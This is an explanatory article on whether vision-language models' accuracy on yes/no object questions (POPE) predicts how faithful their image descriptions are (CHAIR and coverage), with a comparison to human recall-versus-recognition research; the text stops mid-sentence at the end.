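# Does a model's skill at verification predict how faithful its own outputs are?

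## Two tests of a vision-language model: describing an image and answering yes or no about it

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers mainly test these models by asking for a free description of an image or by asking a closed question about it, usually one with a yes-or-no answer. The two tests can give conflicting results even for the same model and image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, give an example with LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023. They asked it to describe a photograph in detail, and the description included a "clock mounted on the wall", although there was no clock. They then asked the same model "Is there a clock in the image?" and it answered "No".

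The clock is one example, but Chen and colleagues found the pattern often enough in the captions of 500 images to build a training method on it. The general question is whether a model that does well on yes/no questions about images also writes descriptions that a user can trust. The answer depends on how each test works and on what "predict" means.

### How a model writes a caption

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. A vision encoder turns the image into arrays of numbers, a connecting network translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the text. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on pairs of images and texts, and finally tune the combined model on instructions with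 suitable answers. The language model has therefore learned a lot about which words go together before it receives any images.

The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and starts again. For an image *v*, a prompt *q* and a caption of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole caption is

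$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid v,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v,\,q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the image and on every token before it, and either can make a word likely. Someone who has read "A kitchen with a stove and a" can guess "sink" without seeing the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found wrong guesses of this kind in an earlier generation of captioning systems, where the word "kitchen" often came before an invented sink and "laying" before an invented bed. They also compared one system's captions with those it produced when blocked from naming absent objects. The words after an invented object differed 47.3 per cent of the time, so a false word often changes the rest of the sentence too.

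Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured how much the image influences LLaVA-1.5 as it writes a caption. At each step, they computed the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image and measured the distance between the two sets. A larger distance means the image has more influence. For object words, the distance was large at first and dropped sharply after roughly the first fifth of the caption. In a sample of 100 captions, the rate of invented objects was about ten times as high in the remaining four fifths as in the first fifth.

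A larger count found a more gradual increase. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, checked 1,500 captions from the same model sentence by sentence. Absent objects made up 4.12 per cent of the object mentions in the first sentence, 6.81 per cent in the second, 9.74 per cent in the third and 17.92 per cent from the fourth on. Neither count proves that the accumulated text causes the errors, because a description usually starts with the largest and most obvious things in the picture, and later sentences have to deal with harder ones. Experiments give better evidence. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that changes to the image or the text context made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, which suggests that length alone is not the cause.

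Most of these mechanisms are absent when the model answers a yes/no question, because it has not yet written any sentences to continue. But the question names an object, which can itself bias the model towards "yes".

### Faithfulness and the CHAIR score

Faithfulness is how far the input, here the image, supports what a model writes. A hallucination is content that the input does not support. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stresses in its definition that this content is often plausible, so a reader who cannot see the image is unlikely to notice it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely not in the image from objects whose presence nobody could verify from it, such as the contents of a closed bag. Most measurements cover the simplest case, whether a whole object is present, and leave aside colours, numbers and positions.

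The standard measure for free descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The paper's example is a photograph of a woman on the phone. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*", but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is false, so the caption's CHAIR_I is 1/3. A second system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero. Across both captions, one of the five object mentions is false, so CHAIR_I is 20 per cent. CHAIR_S is 50 per cent because one of the two captions contains an error.

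A program does the counting. It looks up the words of the caption in a list of synonyms for the 80 kinds of object that annotators have marked in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It then checks each match against the annotators' labels and against captions that people wrote for the same picture. It needs both sources because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the human captions leave out much of what is in the scene.

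Matching words in this way also produces errors. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, point out that it counts "toilet seat" as a chair, and counts a remark about a fruit display being attractive to "customers" as a claim that people are in the picture. They measured precision against human judgement and found 91 per cent for CHAIR and 96 per cent for their own method, which uses language models to judge what the description implies.

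The prompt matters even more. When Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA model for "a short caption", its CHAIR_I was 10.5 per cent and its CHAIR_S 32.7 per cent. When they asked for "a brief description", its answers were longer and the scores rose to 18.8 and 62.7 per cent. The change of prompt also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_I. A CHAIR score therefore depends on the prompt and the typical length of the answers, as well as on the model.

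### Why coverage has to be counted as well

CHAIR counts false mentions but does not penalize omissions. Kaul and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model correctly names one object in a single caption and writes "A natural scene" for every other image in the test. The model has mentioned one object and invented none, so it gets a perfect score of 0/1 even though it is useless.

The remedy is to report coverage too. Wang and colleagues define it as

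$$\text{Cover}=\frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

Suppose the annotators had listed five objects in the telephone picture: a woman, a phone, a handbag, a car and a tree. Four possible captions would score as follows.

| Objects in the caption | CHAIR_I | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 0% | 20% |
| woman, phone | 0% | 40% |
| woman, phone, bench | 33% | 40% |
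| woman, phone, handbag, car, bench | 20% | 80% |

The last caption wrongly mentions a bench, as the third does, but it scores better on CHAIR_I because it also mentions more objects that are in the image. The two captions score equally badly on CHAIR_S.

The same trade-off appears in real models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen-VL invented 5.5 per cent of the objects it mentioned and covered 49.4 per cent of those in the images. CogVLM invented almost the same share, 5.6 per cent, but covered 57.2 per cent. MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0 per cent but invented 13.6 per cent of the objects it mentioned. When the researchers cut the answers off at different lengths, longer answers had both higher coverage and more hallucination.

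A developer can therefore lower CHAIR without improving the model's perception of images. Han and colleagues halved LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S, from 21.93 to 10.87 per cent, without changing the model, by deleting the first weakly supported sentence in each caption and everything after it. Liu and colleagues warn that shorter or less informative captions can "hack" the metric. They and *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) add an F1 score, which combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Readers differ in how much omission they accept. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, in which some valued correctness more and others valued coverage more.

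### How POPE builds its questions

Li and colleagues were dissatisfied with CHAIR, so they developed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It uses discriminative probes, which are closed questions, to test verification, the ability to judge whether a stated claim is correct. Every question has the form "Is there a car in the image?", and only the name of the object changes.

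The test uses 500 COCO images, each with more than three annotated objects. It has six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about lures, which are objects that are absent. A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets exactly half of the questions right.

The test comes in three versions, which differ only in the lures:

- In the random version, the lures are any objects that are not in the image.
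- In the popular version, they are the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image happens to lack.
- In the adversarial version, they are the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects that are present.

For a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard on an otherwise empty desk, a random lure might be a giraffe, a popular one a person, and an adversarial one a computer mouse. Li and colleagues chose the popular and adversarial lures because models tend to hallucinate the same kinds of objects in captions. For the four models they examined, between 42 and 55 per cent of the hallucinated objects in captions came from the ten most frequent categories. The harder lures lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best model in their test, which answered 88.7 per cent of the questions correctly with random lures, 81.4 per cent with popular ones and 74.4 per cent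 with adversarial ones.

They also argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. The standard deviation of LLaVA's F1 score on POPE was 0.78 points across four wordings of the question, while that of its CHAIR_I score was 3.22 points across four caption prompts. But LLaVA is a poor choice for this comparison because it answered yes to at least 95 per cent of the questions under the standard wording, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 score of about 67 however the question is phrased. LLaVA's four F1 scores were between 66.7 and 68.7.

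POPE also covers only a small share of the possible objects. Kaul and colleagues note that its three versions together ask about at most 12 of the 80 categories per image. When they ran a complete version with all 80, the precision of LLaVA-1.5 (the share of its yes answers that were right) fell from 81.9 to 58.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that POPE badly underestimates hallucination. Part of the fall occurs because absent categories far outnumber present ones in the complete version, so even a low rate of wrong yes answers produces many errors. But the same imbalance exists when a model describes an image freely, because it can name any object and most objects are absent.

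### Why the connection matters

A few lines of code can score the answers to a yes/no test, while free descriptions need either a matching program, which makes errors, or a second model to read them. For 5,000 descriptions and 80 categories, the method of Kaul and colleagues requires 400,000 judgements from each language model for each wording of the question, and they use three models and three wordings. No single measure has replaced the others. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models, current practice is to report CHAIR and POPE scores alongside the older measures of caption quality.

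People use the descriptions, though, and newer models still make things up. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a range of models on 900 yes/no and 1,270 open-ended questions. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 23.4 per cent of the yes/no questions and 39.3 per cent of the open-ended ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the format. They also found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and 5.1. On a test that spreads the objects over several images, *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports scores of 64.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.1 per cent for GPT-5, against an average of 36.1 per cent over 29 models.

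Scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, often relies on a model to judge another model's output or its own. For example, Chen and colleagues use a model's judgments of its own descriptions to train it. After each sentence of a description, they ask the model whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image, and they use the probability of the answer "No" as part of the reward. How well this reward works depends on how closely the model's answers match the faithfulness of its sentences.

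### Three senses of "predict"

Whether verification predicts faithfulness can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

Someone choosing between models needs to know whether POPE scores predict which models describe images more faithfully. A researcher can test this by ranking a dozen models by POPE score and again by the faithfulness of their descriptions. If the two rankings agree, the simpler yes-or-no test can substitute for evaluating descriptions. The comparison has to account for coverage and caption length, because a terse model can rank first on faithfulness just by saying little.

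A user with a finished caption needs to predict, within one model, whether each claim is true. If the model has mentioned a clock, for example, does its answer to "Is there a clock?" indicate whether the image shows one? When a model checks its own claims in this way, it is called self-verification. A useful checker must accept true claims as well as reject false ones, because a model that always answered no would catch every error but also remove everything true from the caption.

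A developer needs to know whether training that raises a model's POPE score will also make its descriptions more faithful. It may do so if the model has become better at recognising objects. But the model may only have learned to answer "no" more readily, which wouldn't help in a free description, where nobody asks it about absent objects.

Either relation can hold without the other. Models could rank the same on both tests even if each one confirmed, when asked yes or no, every object it had invented in its captions. Better recognition would then help on both tests, but self-verification would catch none of the invented objects. It is just as possible that each model rejects most of its own inventions and the rankings still disagree, because some models write three times as much as others.

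## Three answers to whether checking predicts describing

Researchers disagree about what connects the two tests. Some think both measure a single ability, recognising what is in an image. Others think describing an image and answering a question about it are separate abilities with separate causes of error. A third view is that models check claims better than they produce them, so a model's answers can correct its descriptions. These views lead to different expectations about rankings of models, self-verification and training.

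### One shared ability

One answer is that checking and describing draw on a shared ability, because both rely on the same visual information. In a model such as LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder turns an image into the same arrays of numbers whatever the user asks. If those numbers contain no usable information about a small clock on a shelf, the model can only guess, both when it writes a caption and when it answers a question about clocks. On this view, yes/no questions and captions measure the same ability, but captions measure it with more noise because a CHAIR score also depends on how much the model writes, which objects it leaves out and how well a program matches the words.

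Li and colleagues' comparison of prompts supports this view. LLaVA's CHAIR_I varied far more with the wording of the prompt than its F1 score on POPE did. The standard deviation was almost a quarter of the mean for CHAIR_I and about 1 per cent of the mean for F1. The encoder's output was the same for "a short caption" and "a brief description", so if both tests measure recognition, the variation in CHAIR_I is measurement error. LLaVA answers yes to almost everything, which explains much of why its F1 score was steady but not why its CHAIR_I varied.

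They also compared answers with captions, using InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 because these two models gave a more balanced mix of yes and no. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 and mentioned five of them. This is limited evidence that answers and captions agree, since a caption names only a few objects and would leave out most absent ones anyway. The objects that the captions did mention are more informative. InstructBLIP answered yes about all 664 of its mentioned objects, and MiniGPT-4 about 961 of 1,034. If InstructBLIP invented any of the 664, it also confirmed them when asked, as one would expect if the invention came from a mistake about the image.

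The errors on the two tests also have a similar pattern. In captions of images with a dining table, between 56 and 66 per cent of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the collection. On POPE, models most often get questions wrong when the object in question frequently appears with those in the image. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, InstructBLIP came first and MiniGPT-4 second on both tests. InstructBLIP's captions averaged only 7.5 words, which helps its CHAIR score, but MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions in response to the "brief description" prompt and still invented a smaller share of objects than the remaining three.

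Li and colleagues do not extend the claim to everything a model does with images. On one set of photographs, MiniGPT-4 had a higher POPE score than LLaVA (72.5 against 66.6) but did worse on open questions that need some reasoning (38.7 against 50.5). If checking and describing share an ability, it is recognizing objects.

### Separate abilities

Kaul and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. A Type I hallucination occurs in response to an open-ended prompt with a very large set of possible answers, such as "What is happening in this image?" A Type II hallucination is a wrong answer to a question about a specific thing with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.

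In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a street photograph as showing a man hanging clothes on a clothesline attached to a moving car, which they count as Type I. When they asked whether there was a traffic light, which the description had not mentioned, it said the man was standing near one, which is Type II. In another example, a model correctly answered that a picture of a fruit shop showed a banana and no person, apple or orange, but its detailed description then put apples on the left and oranges in the middle. So a model can make an error when describing an image that it doesn't make when answering questions about it, or the reverse. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two types are "disconnected", and they found only a weak relation between the two rankings of 11 models.

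The usual explanation is that a model writing a description relies heavily on language priors (its expectations about which words follow which) and on the words it has already written. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for signs of this in 16,000 InstructBLIP captions. People had marked each passage in the captions as accurate, inaccurate, a subjective interpretation or impossible to judge. The inaccurate passages were concentrated later in the captions.

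They suggest two reasons. One is that an early mistake can lead to related mistakes, because the model continues from its own text. The other is that models follow patterns learned in training. For example, LLaVA-1.5 usually opens with "This image features" and begins a later paragraph with "In addition to", after which it has to name something else, even if the image contains nothing else it can recognise.

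Sun and colleagues then removed the image. They first let LLaVA-1.5 write a caption, choosing the most probable token at every step. They then fed the same caption through the model without the image and recorded the probabilities it assigned at each step. To compare the two sets of probabilities, *P* with the image and *Q* without it, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2 it is

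$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where *w* runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the image makes no difference to the next token and 1 when the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. A substantial share of the tokens had low values. Within a sentence, the first tokens depended more on the image and the later ones more on the preceding text.

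This result is suggestive at best, because Sun and colleagues show it for a single image, and a faithful caption would also contain many tokens with low values where grammar alone makes the word predictable. For example, the next word after "in the middle of" is probably "the", with or without a picture. The more important question is whether the image influences the words that name objects. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on this, since they measured object words over the course of LLaVA-1.5's captions.

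*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* describes two experiments that left the model less to describe. The researchers cropped each image to a central square with about a third of its area in one, and in the other they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the response in both experiments. The researchers attribute this to the model running out of objects it can recognise but continuing until the description seems complete. They also gave the models five different prompts for each image. About 70 per cent of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five responses. These objects recurred even though the wording and the preceding text had changed, so they must have had something to do with the image. The model could have misperceived a shape, as the shared-ability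 view suggests, or it could have recognised a kitchen and added what kitchens usually contain.

There is more direct evidence for separate processes inside the model. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, interfered with attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. LLaVA-1.5 receives the image first, then the user's text, and then writes its answer. Information about the image can therefore reach the answer directly, or it can pass through the user's text. The researchers blocked the direct route and ran both tests again:

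| LLaVA-1.5 | Direct route open | Direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random lures | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| POPE accuracy, popular lures | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial lures | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| CHAIR_I | 14.6% | 32.4% |
| CHAIR_S | 52.2% | 62.4% |

The yes/no answers barely got worse, while the share of invented objects in the captions more than doubled. This is probably because the question "Is there a car in the image?" names the object, so the model can combine the word "car" with the image before it starts to answer. "Describe the image" names no object, so the model probably has to use the image again for every object it mentions.

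Qian and colleagues also compared methods that reduce hallucination while the model is running. One contrasts the model's predictions for the image with those for a distorted copy. It raised POPE accuracy with random lures from 85.1 to 86.3 per cent but worsened CHAIR_I from 14.6 to 16.1 per cent. Another switches off attention heads (the parallel units that perform attention) that give more weight to text than to the image. It roughly halved CHAIR_I, to 7.5 per cent, and left POPE accuracy almost unchanged at 85.0 per cent. Two other methods, including their own, improved both scores, so the scores sometimes improve together.

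Someone who believes in a shared ability can reply that both routes start from the same encoded image, and that a better encoder would help on both tests. The relevant division may also be between answer formats in general rather than between checking and describing. Qian and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how strongly they promoted right or wrong answers. The rankings for two versions of the yes/no test had a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when the researchers turned the yes/no questions into multiple-choice questions about the same images, even though both formats ask the model to judge stated options.

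### Checking as the stronger ability

Chen and colleagues agree that language priors cause many of the errors in descriptions, but they draw a more optimistic conclusion. They call the difference between the two tests the "Generative-Discriminative Gap" and argue that a model's descriptions are less accurate than its perception. In free description, a plausible continuation can override what the model has recognised. A question about one specific object leaves less room for this, so the model's answers come closer to what it can perceive.

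*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case. It calls yes/no questions "inherently easier" because the answer is short and refers to one thing, while learned associations can influence a long caption at many points. Both teams report that, for many of the objects they invented, models answer "no" when asked whether the object is present. Both use these answers as a training signal, which avoids paying for a stronger model to supervise the weaker one. Han and colleagues also need no labelled images, whereas Chen and colleagues still check complete descriptions against COCO's labels.

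Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that producing valid text is harder than recognising it. Their model is a probability distribution $\hat p$ over plausible texts, which are either valid (the set *V*) or errors (the set *E*). The model's error rate is the probability that it produces a text from *E*:

$$\text{err}=\hat p(E)$$

They turn this generator into a checker by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise. They test the checker on a mixture that is half valid texts, drawn from the error-free distribution *p* that supplied the training data, and half errors picked at random. If err_iiv is the share of this mixture that the checker gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), then

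$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

In the proof, *A* is the set of texts the checker accepts. Because each half of the mixture has weight one half, twice the checker's error rate is the share of valid texts it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the generator's probability of producing an accepted error is at least the share of errors the checker accepts. If the checker rejects some share of the valid texts, and the model gives *A* about the same total probability as the training distribution does, the model must put about that share of its own probability on rejected texts. Only a little of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, can fall on valid texts, because there are |*V*| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest falls on errors. δ is the difference between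 the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to *A*, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training.

For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is close to zero. Under the bound, a model whose checker is wrong 20 per cent of the time must then produce a wrong date at least about 40 per cent of the time.

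This supports the idea of a limit, because a poor checker implies a poor generator. But a model could have an excellent checker and still produce many errors. The theorem also uses a different checker from the one that matters for captions. Kalai and colleagues build theirs from the probabilities the model assigns to text, whereas Chen and colleagues ask the model a question. If a model readily writes a caption with an invented clock, that caption would probably pass the probability test, even if the model answers "No" when asked about the clock. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model would reject its own inventions.

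### The Generative AI Paradox

A result from 2023 seems to point the other way. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models can produce work that they do not understand, while people usually need to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. They stated the hypothesis relative to people. If *g* is performance at generating and *u* is performance at understanding, then for a task *t*

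$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

A person who generates as well as the model should understand better than it does, by more than a reasonably large margin ε.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation and common sense. In one version, the model wrote an answer and people judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to pick the correct answer from several candidates. Paid online workers served as the human comparison. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 sets both models did.

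GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how hard the wrong candidates were to rule out. On XSUM, a summarisation task, it chose the correct summary every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly false. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 had written the subtly false summaries itself, from documents in which the researchers had swapped a few names, so it may have preferred them partly for their style.

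In another experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that one of them had sketched the house once. West and colleagues found that the models often made this kind of error, and that people did better on questions about the same texts.

The image comparison required different systems for its two halves. The image generator Midjourney produced pictures from written descriptions, and the matching models CLIP and OpenCLIP chose which of two pictures fitted a description. On descriptions from COCO, Midjourney succeeded 85 per cent of the time, while the best matching model chose correctly 87.5 per cent of the time and people 92.9 per cent. On DrawBench, a harder set, the figures were 62.6, 84.5 and 100 per cent. The matching models did worse than people, as the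 hypothesis requires, but better than the generator.

The paradox is thus compatible with the basic form of the one-way view. West and colleagues showed that models check worse than people with similar generating skill would, not that models generally check worse than they generate. In one test, they asked GPT-4 to write text that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, and then asked it whether the text met them. GPT-4 was often better at checking than at writing. Checking whether a clock is in a picture is more like checking these conditions than like choosing between two fluent summaries.

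Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made the comparison without people. A model answered each question several times. The score of a randomly chosen answer measured generation, and the score of the answer that the model itself picked as best measured discrimination:

$$\text{DG-DIFF}=S_{\text{disc}}-S_{\text{gen}}$$

The 56 experiments covered models from the LLaMA, GPT and other families on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of them, letting a model pick among its own answers was not significantly better than choosing at random. Picking raised LLaMA-3 70B's score from 77.7 to 78.8 per cent on the mathematics problems, but lowered the small LLaMA-2 7B's from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent on trivia. Picking cannot help when all of a model's answers to a question are wrong in the same way, but the LLaMA-2 7B result shows that a model's judgement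 can also make its results much worse.

*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) followed up on *The Generative AI Paradox* by testing models as judges. In one example, GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer as wrong. The paper also describes cases where GPT-4 could judge answers to questions that it could not answer itself.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tasks also differ from checking a caption. A model that judges its own answer to a trivia question has no more information than when it wrote the answer, whereas a model that checks a caption still has the image and is given the object to look for. The one-way view could therefore be right about images and wrong about trivia.

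### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions for each sense of "predict":

| View | Across models | Within one model | When training improves one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | The two rankings agree, once caption length and coverage are taken into account | The model confirms most of the objects it has invented | The other ability improves as well |
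| Separate abilities | The two rankings agree weakly or not at all | The model confirms its inventions about as often as other absent objects that are equally plausible | The other ability may stay the same or get worse |
| Checking is stronger | Poor checkers never write faithful and detailed descriptions, but good checkers may or may not | The model rejects many of its inventions and accepts nearly all of its true claims | Descriptions can improve without better checking, but better checking helps them only if someone uses it to correct them |

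If describing and answering are separate abilities within a model, self-verification should be useful. Descriptions and answers would go wrong for unrelated reasons, so a mistake in the caption would be unlikely to recur in the answer. Self-verification should fail on the shared-ability view, because a model that has mistaken a plate for a clock will make the same mistake when someone asks about it.

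Separate abilities are harder to distinguish from a one-way relation, because a model would reject many of the objects it invented on either view. Its correct descriptions help tell the two views apart. If the relation is one-way, with checking the stronger ability, the model should rarely deny that an object it described correctly is there. If the abilities are separate, it should deny such objects about as often as it denies others that are just as easy to see.

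The one-way view rules out only one pattern across models, in which a model does badly on yes/no questions but still writes faithful, detailed descriptions. The view that the abilities are separate allows this pattern.

These comparisons are only informative if the absent objects in the questions are as plausible as the ones the model invents. Invented objects are usually plausible, so a model may confirm them more often than random absent objects, such as a giraffe in an office, even if checking and describing are separate abilities. A model's general tendency to answer yes or no also matters, because it affects answers about both invented and real objects.

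## Recall and recognition in human memory

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human memory long before vision-language models existed. They compared people's recall with their recognition and disagreed about whether the two depend on one ability or several.

In a free recall test, as Crump Lab's *Memory II* describes it, a person studies a list of words, then writes down as many as possible in any order on a blank sheet of paper. In an old/new recognition test, the person sees words and judges whether each one was on the list ("old") or is a lure ("new"). Free recall resembles a request to describe an image, and recognition resembles a yes/no question about one object. In cued recall, a person studies pairs of words, then sees the first word of a pair and has to produce the second. Wilson and Criss (2017) call cued recall a hybrid because the test provides a cue, as recognition does,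 but the person has to produce the answer.

People usually recognise more than they recall, but it is hard to say by how much. Olson (1975) points out in *Encoding Specificity* that nobody knows how many alternatives a person considers during recall, so there is no clear way to correct for guessing. People may also require different amounts of evidence before answering in the two tests.

### Generate-recognise theory

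Olson describes two early explanations of how recall and recognition differ. In 1890 William James described recall as a search in which a word comes to mind and the person then recognises it as familiar or unfamiliar. In 1904 Robert MacDougall proposed that each studied word leaves a trace that fades with time, and that recall needs a stronger trace than recognition does.

James's idea became generate-recognise theory. Someone trying to recall a word from a list with "table" as a hint first generates candidates, such as "chair", and then checks whether each one was on the list. A recognition test requires only the check, because the tester supplies the candidate. The theory explained why some variables affected recall alone. In a 1967 study that Olson cites, people recalled more words when the words on a list were more strongly associated with each other, but the strength of association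 did not affect recognition. This makes sense if associations help people search and recognition needs no search.

The theory also makes a strict prediction. If recognition is the last step of recall, people must be able to recognise every word that they can recall. Riefer and Batchelder (1995), in *A multinomial modeling analysis of the recognition-failure paradigm*, write this as

$$P(\text{Rn}\mid\text{Rc})=1$$

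where Rn is successful recognition and Rc is successful recall. MacDougall's theory makes the same prediction, because a trace strong enough for recall is more than strong enough for recognition. The one-way view of models has the same form, since it allows a good checker to describe badly but does not allow a poor checker to describe well.

### Words that people recall but do not recognise

The psychologist Endel Tulving found exceptions to this prediction. In *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968), he had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the whole list twice without a mistake. They then missed about 10 per cent of the second words in a recognition test.

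Tulving and Donald Thomson found a much larger effect in 1973. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their procedure:

1. People studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER". They had to remember the word in capitals, and the experimenters told them that the other word might help.
2. They saw a new word, such as "lake", that is strongly associated with the target but suggests a different sense of it. They wrote down six related words, which often included "water".
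3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they recognised as targets from the first step.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the target.

In the third step, people recognised only 24 per cent of the targets that they had written down themselves. In the fourth, they recalled 63 per cent of all the targets. The two percentages have different bases, since the first leaves out targets that people did not write down. Caution could lead even someone with a good memory to circle few words, but it cannot explain why the same person then produced a word they had not circled when given "whisky".

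Tulving and Thomson explained the result with the encoding specificity principle. Under this principle, a cue works only if the person stored the word in a way that fits the cue, however strongly the two are associated in other contexts. People who studied "whisky–WATER" stored water as a drink. When they wrote "water" in response to "lake", they were thinking of something to swim in, so the word did not bring back the earlier memory. Three experiments in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970) had already supported the principle.

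*Encoding specificity revisited* tests this explanation with 60 people by varying how the cues relate to the target. After studying a contrasting pair such as "groom–WOMAN", people recognised 53 per cent of the targets they generated from another contrasting cue ("man") but only 32 per cent of those they generated from a similar one ("female"). But after studying a similar pair such as "milkmaid–WOMAN", they recognised 46 per cent with either kind of cue. A change of context therefore reduced recognition in only one of the two comparisons.

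Olson repeated the 1973 experiment and found the same effect, but mostly for pairs with a noun as the cue and an adjective as the target. He suspected that this was because one word in a pair can bring the other to mind more easily than the reverse. Recall was better than recognition when the cue suggested the target more strongly than the target suggested the cue. Recognition was better when the association was stronger in the other direction, and there was no difference when the two were equally strong. Olson concluded that people try to reconstruct the pair in both tests, starting from whichever word they are given, and that the results did not refute generate-recognise theory.

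Tests with famous names also support the theory. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, people failed to recognise 53.4 per cent of the names they later recalled. *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984) tested whether this depends on how many people share a name. Muter gave 24 students a list of 96 surnames, half of them famous, and asked them to circle the famous ones. The students then tried to recall the famous names from descriptions such as "Author of The Last of the Mohicans: James Fenimore". They had failed to recognise about 35 per cent of the common surnames they recalled, such as Cooper, but only 1.4 per cent of the unusual ones, such as Kierkegaard. Overall recognition was almost the same for both kinds, at 45.8 and 47.4 per cent.

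Muter's explanation is that "Kierkegaard" leads to only one person, while "Cooper" can bring to mind several, and the student may think of one who isn't famous. In this weaker version of generate-recognise theory, people can recognise whatever they can recall as long as both tests lead them to the same memory.

### The Tulving–Wiseman function

In 1975 Tulving and Sandor Wiseman compared results from 12 experiments and found what looked like a general law. It relates the share of all targets that people recognise to the share they recognise among the targets they can recall:

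$$P(\text{Rn}\mid\text{Rc})=P(\text{Rn})+c\,P(\text{Rn})\,[1-P(\text{Rn})],\qquad c\approx 0.5$$

If people recognise half of all targets, the formula predicts that they will recognise 62.5 per cent of the targets they recall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625). The figure would be 50 per cent if recall and recognition were unrelated and 100 per cent if the strict generate-recognise theory were true. So the formula implies only a weak relation between recall and recognition.

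Douglas Hintzman objected that much of this regularity is a mathematical artefact. People cannot both recall and recognise more words than they recognise in total, so

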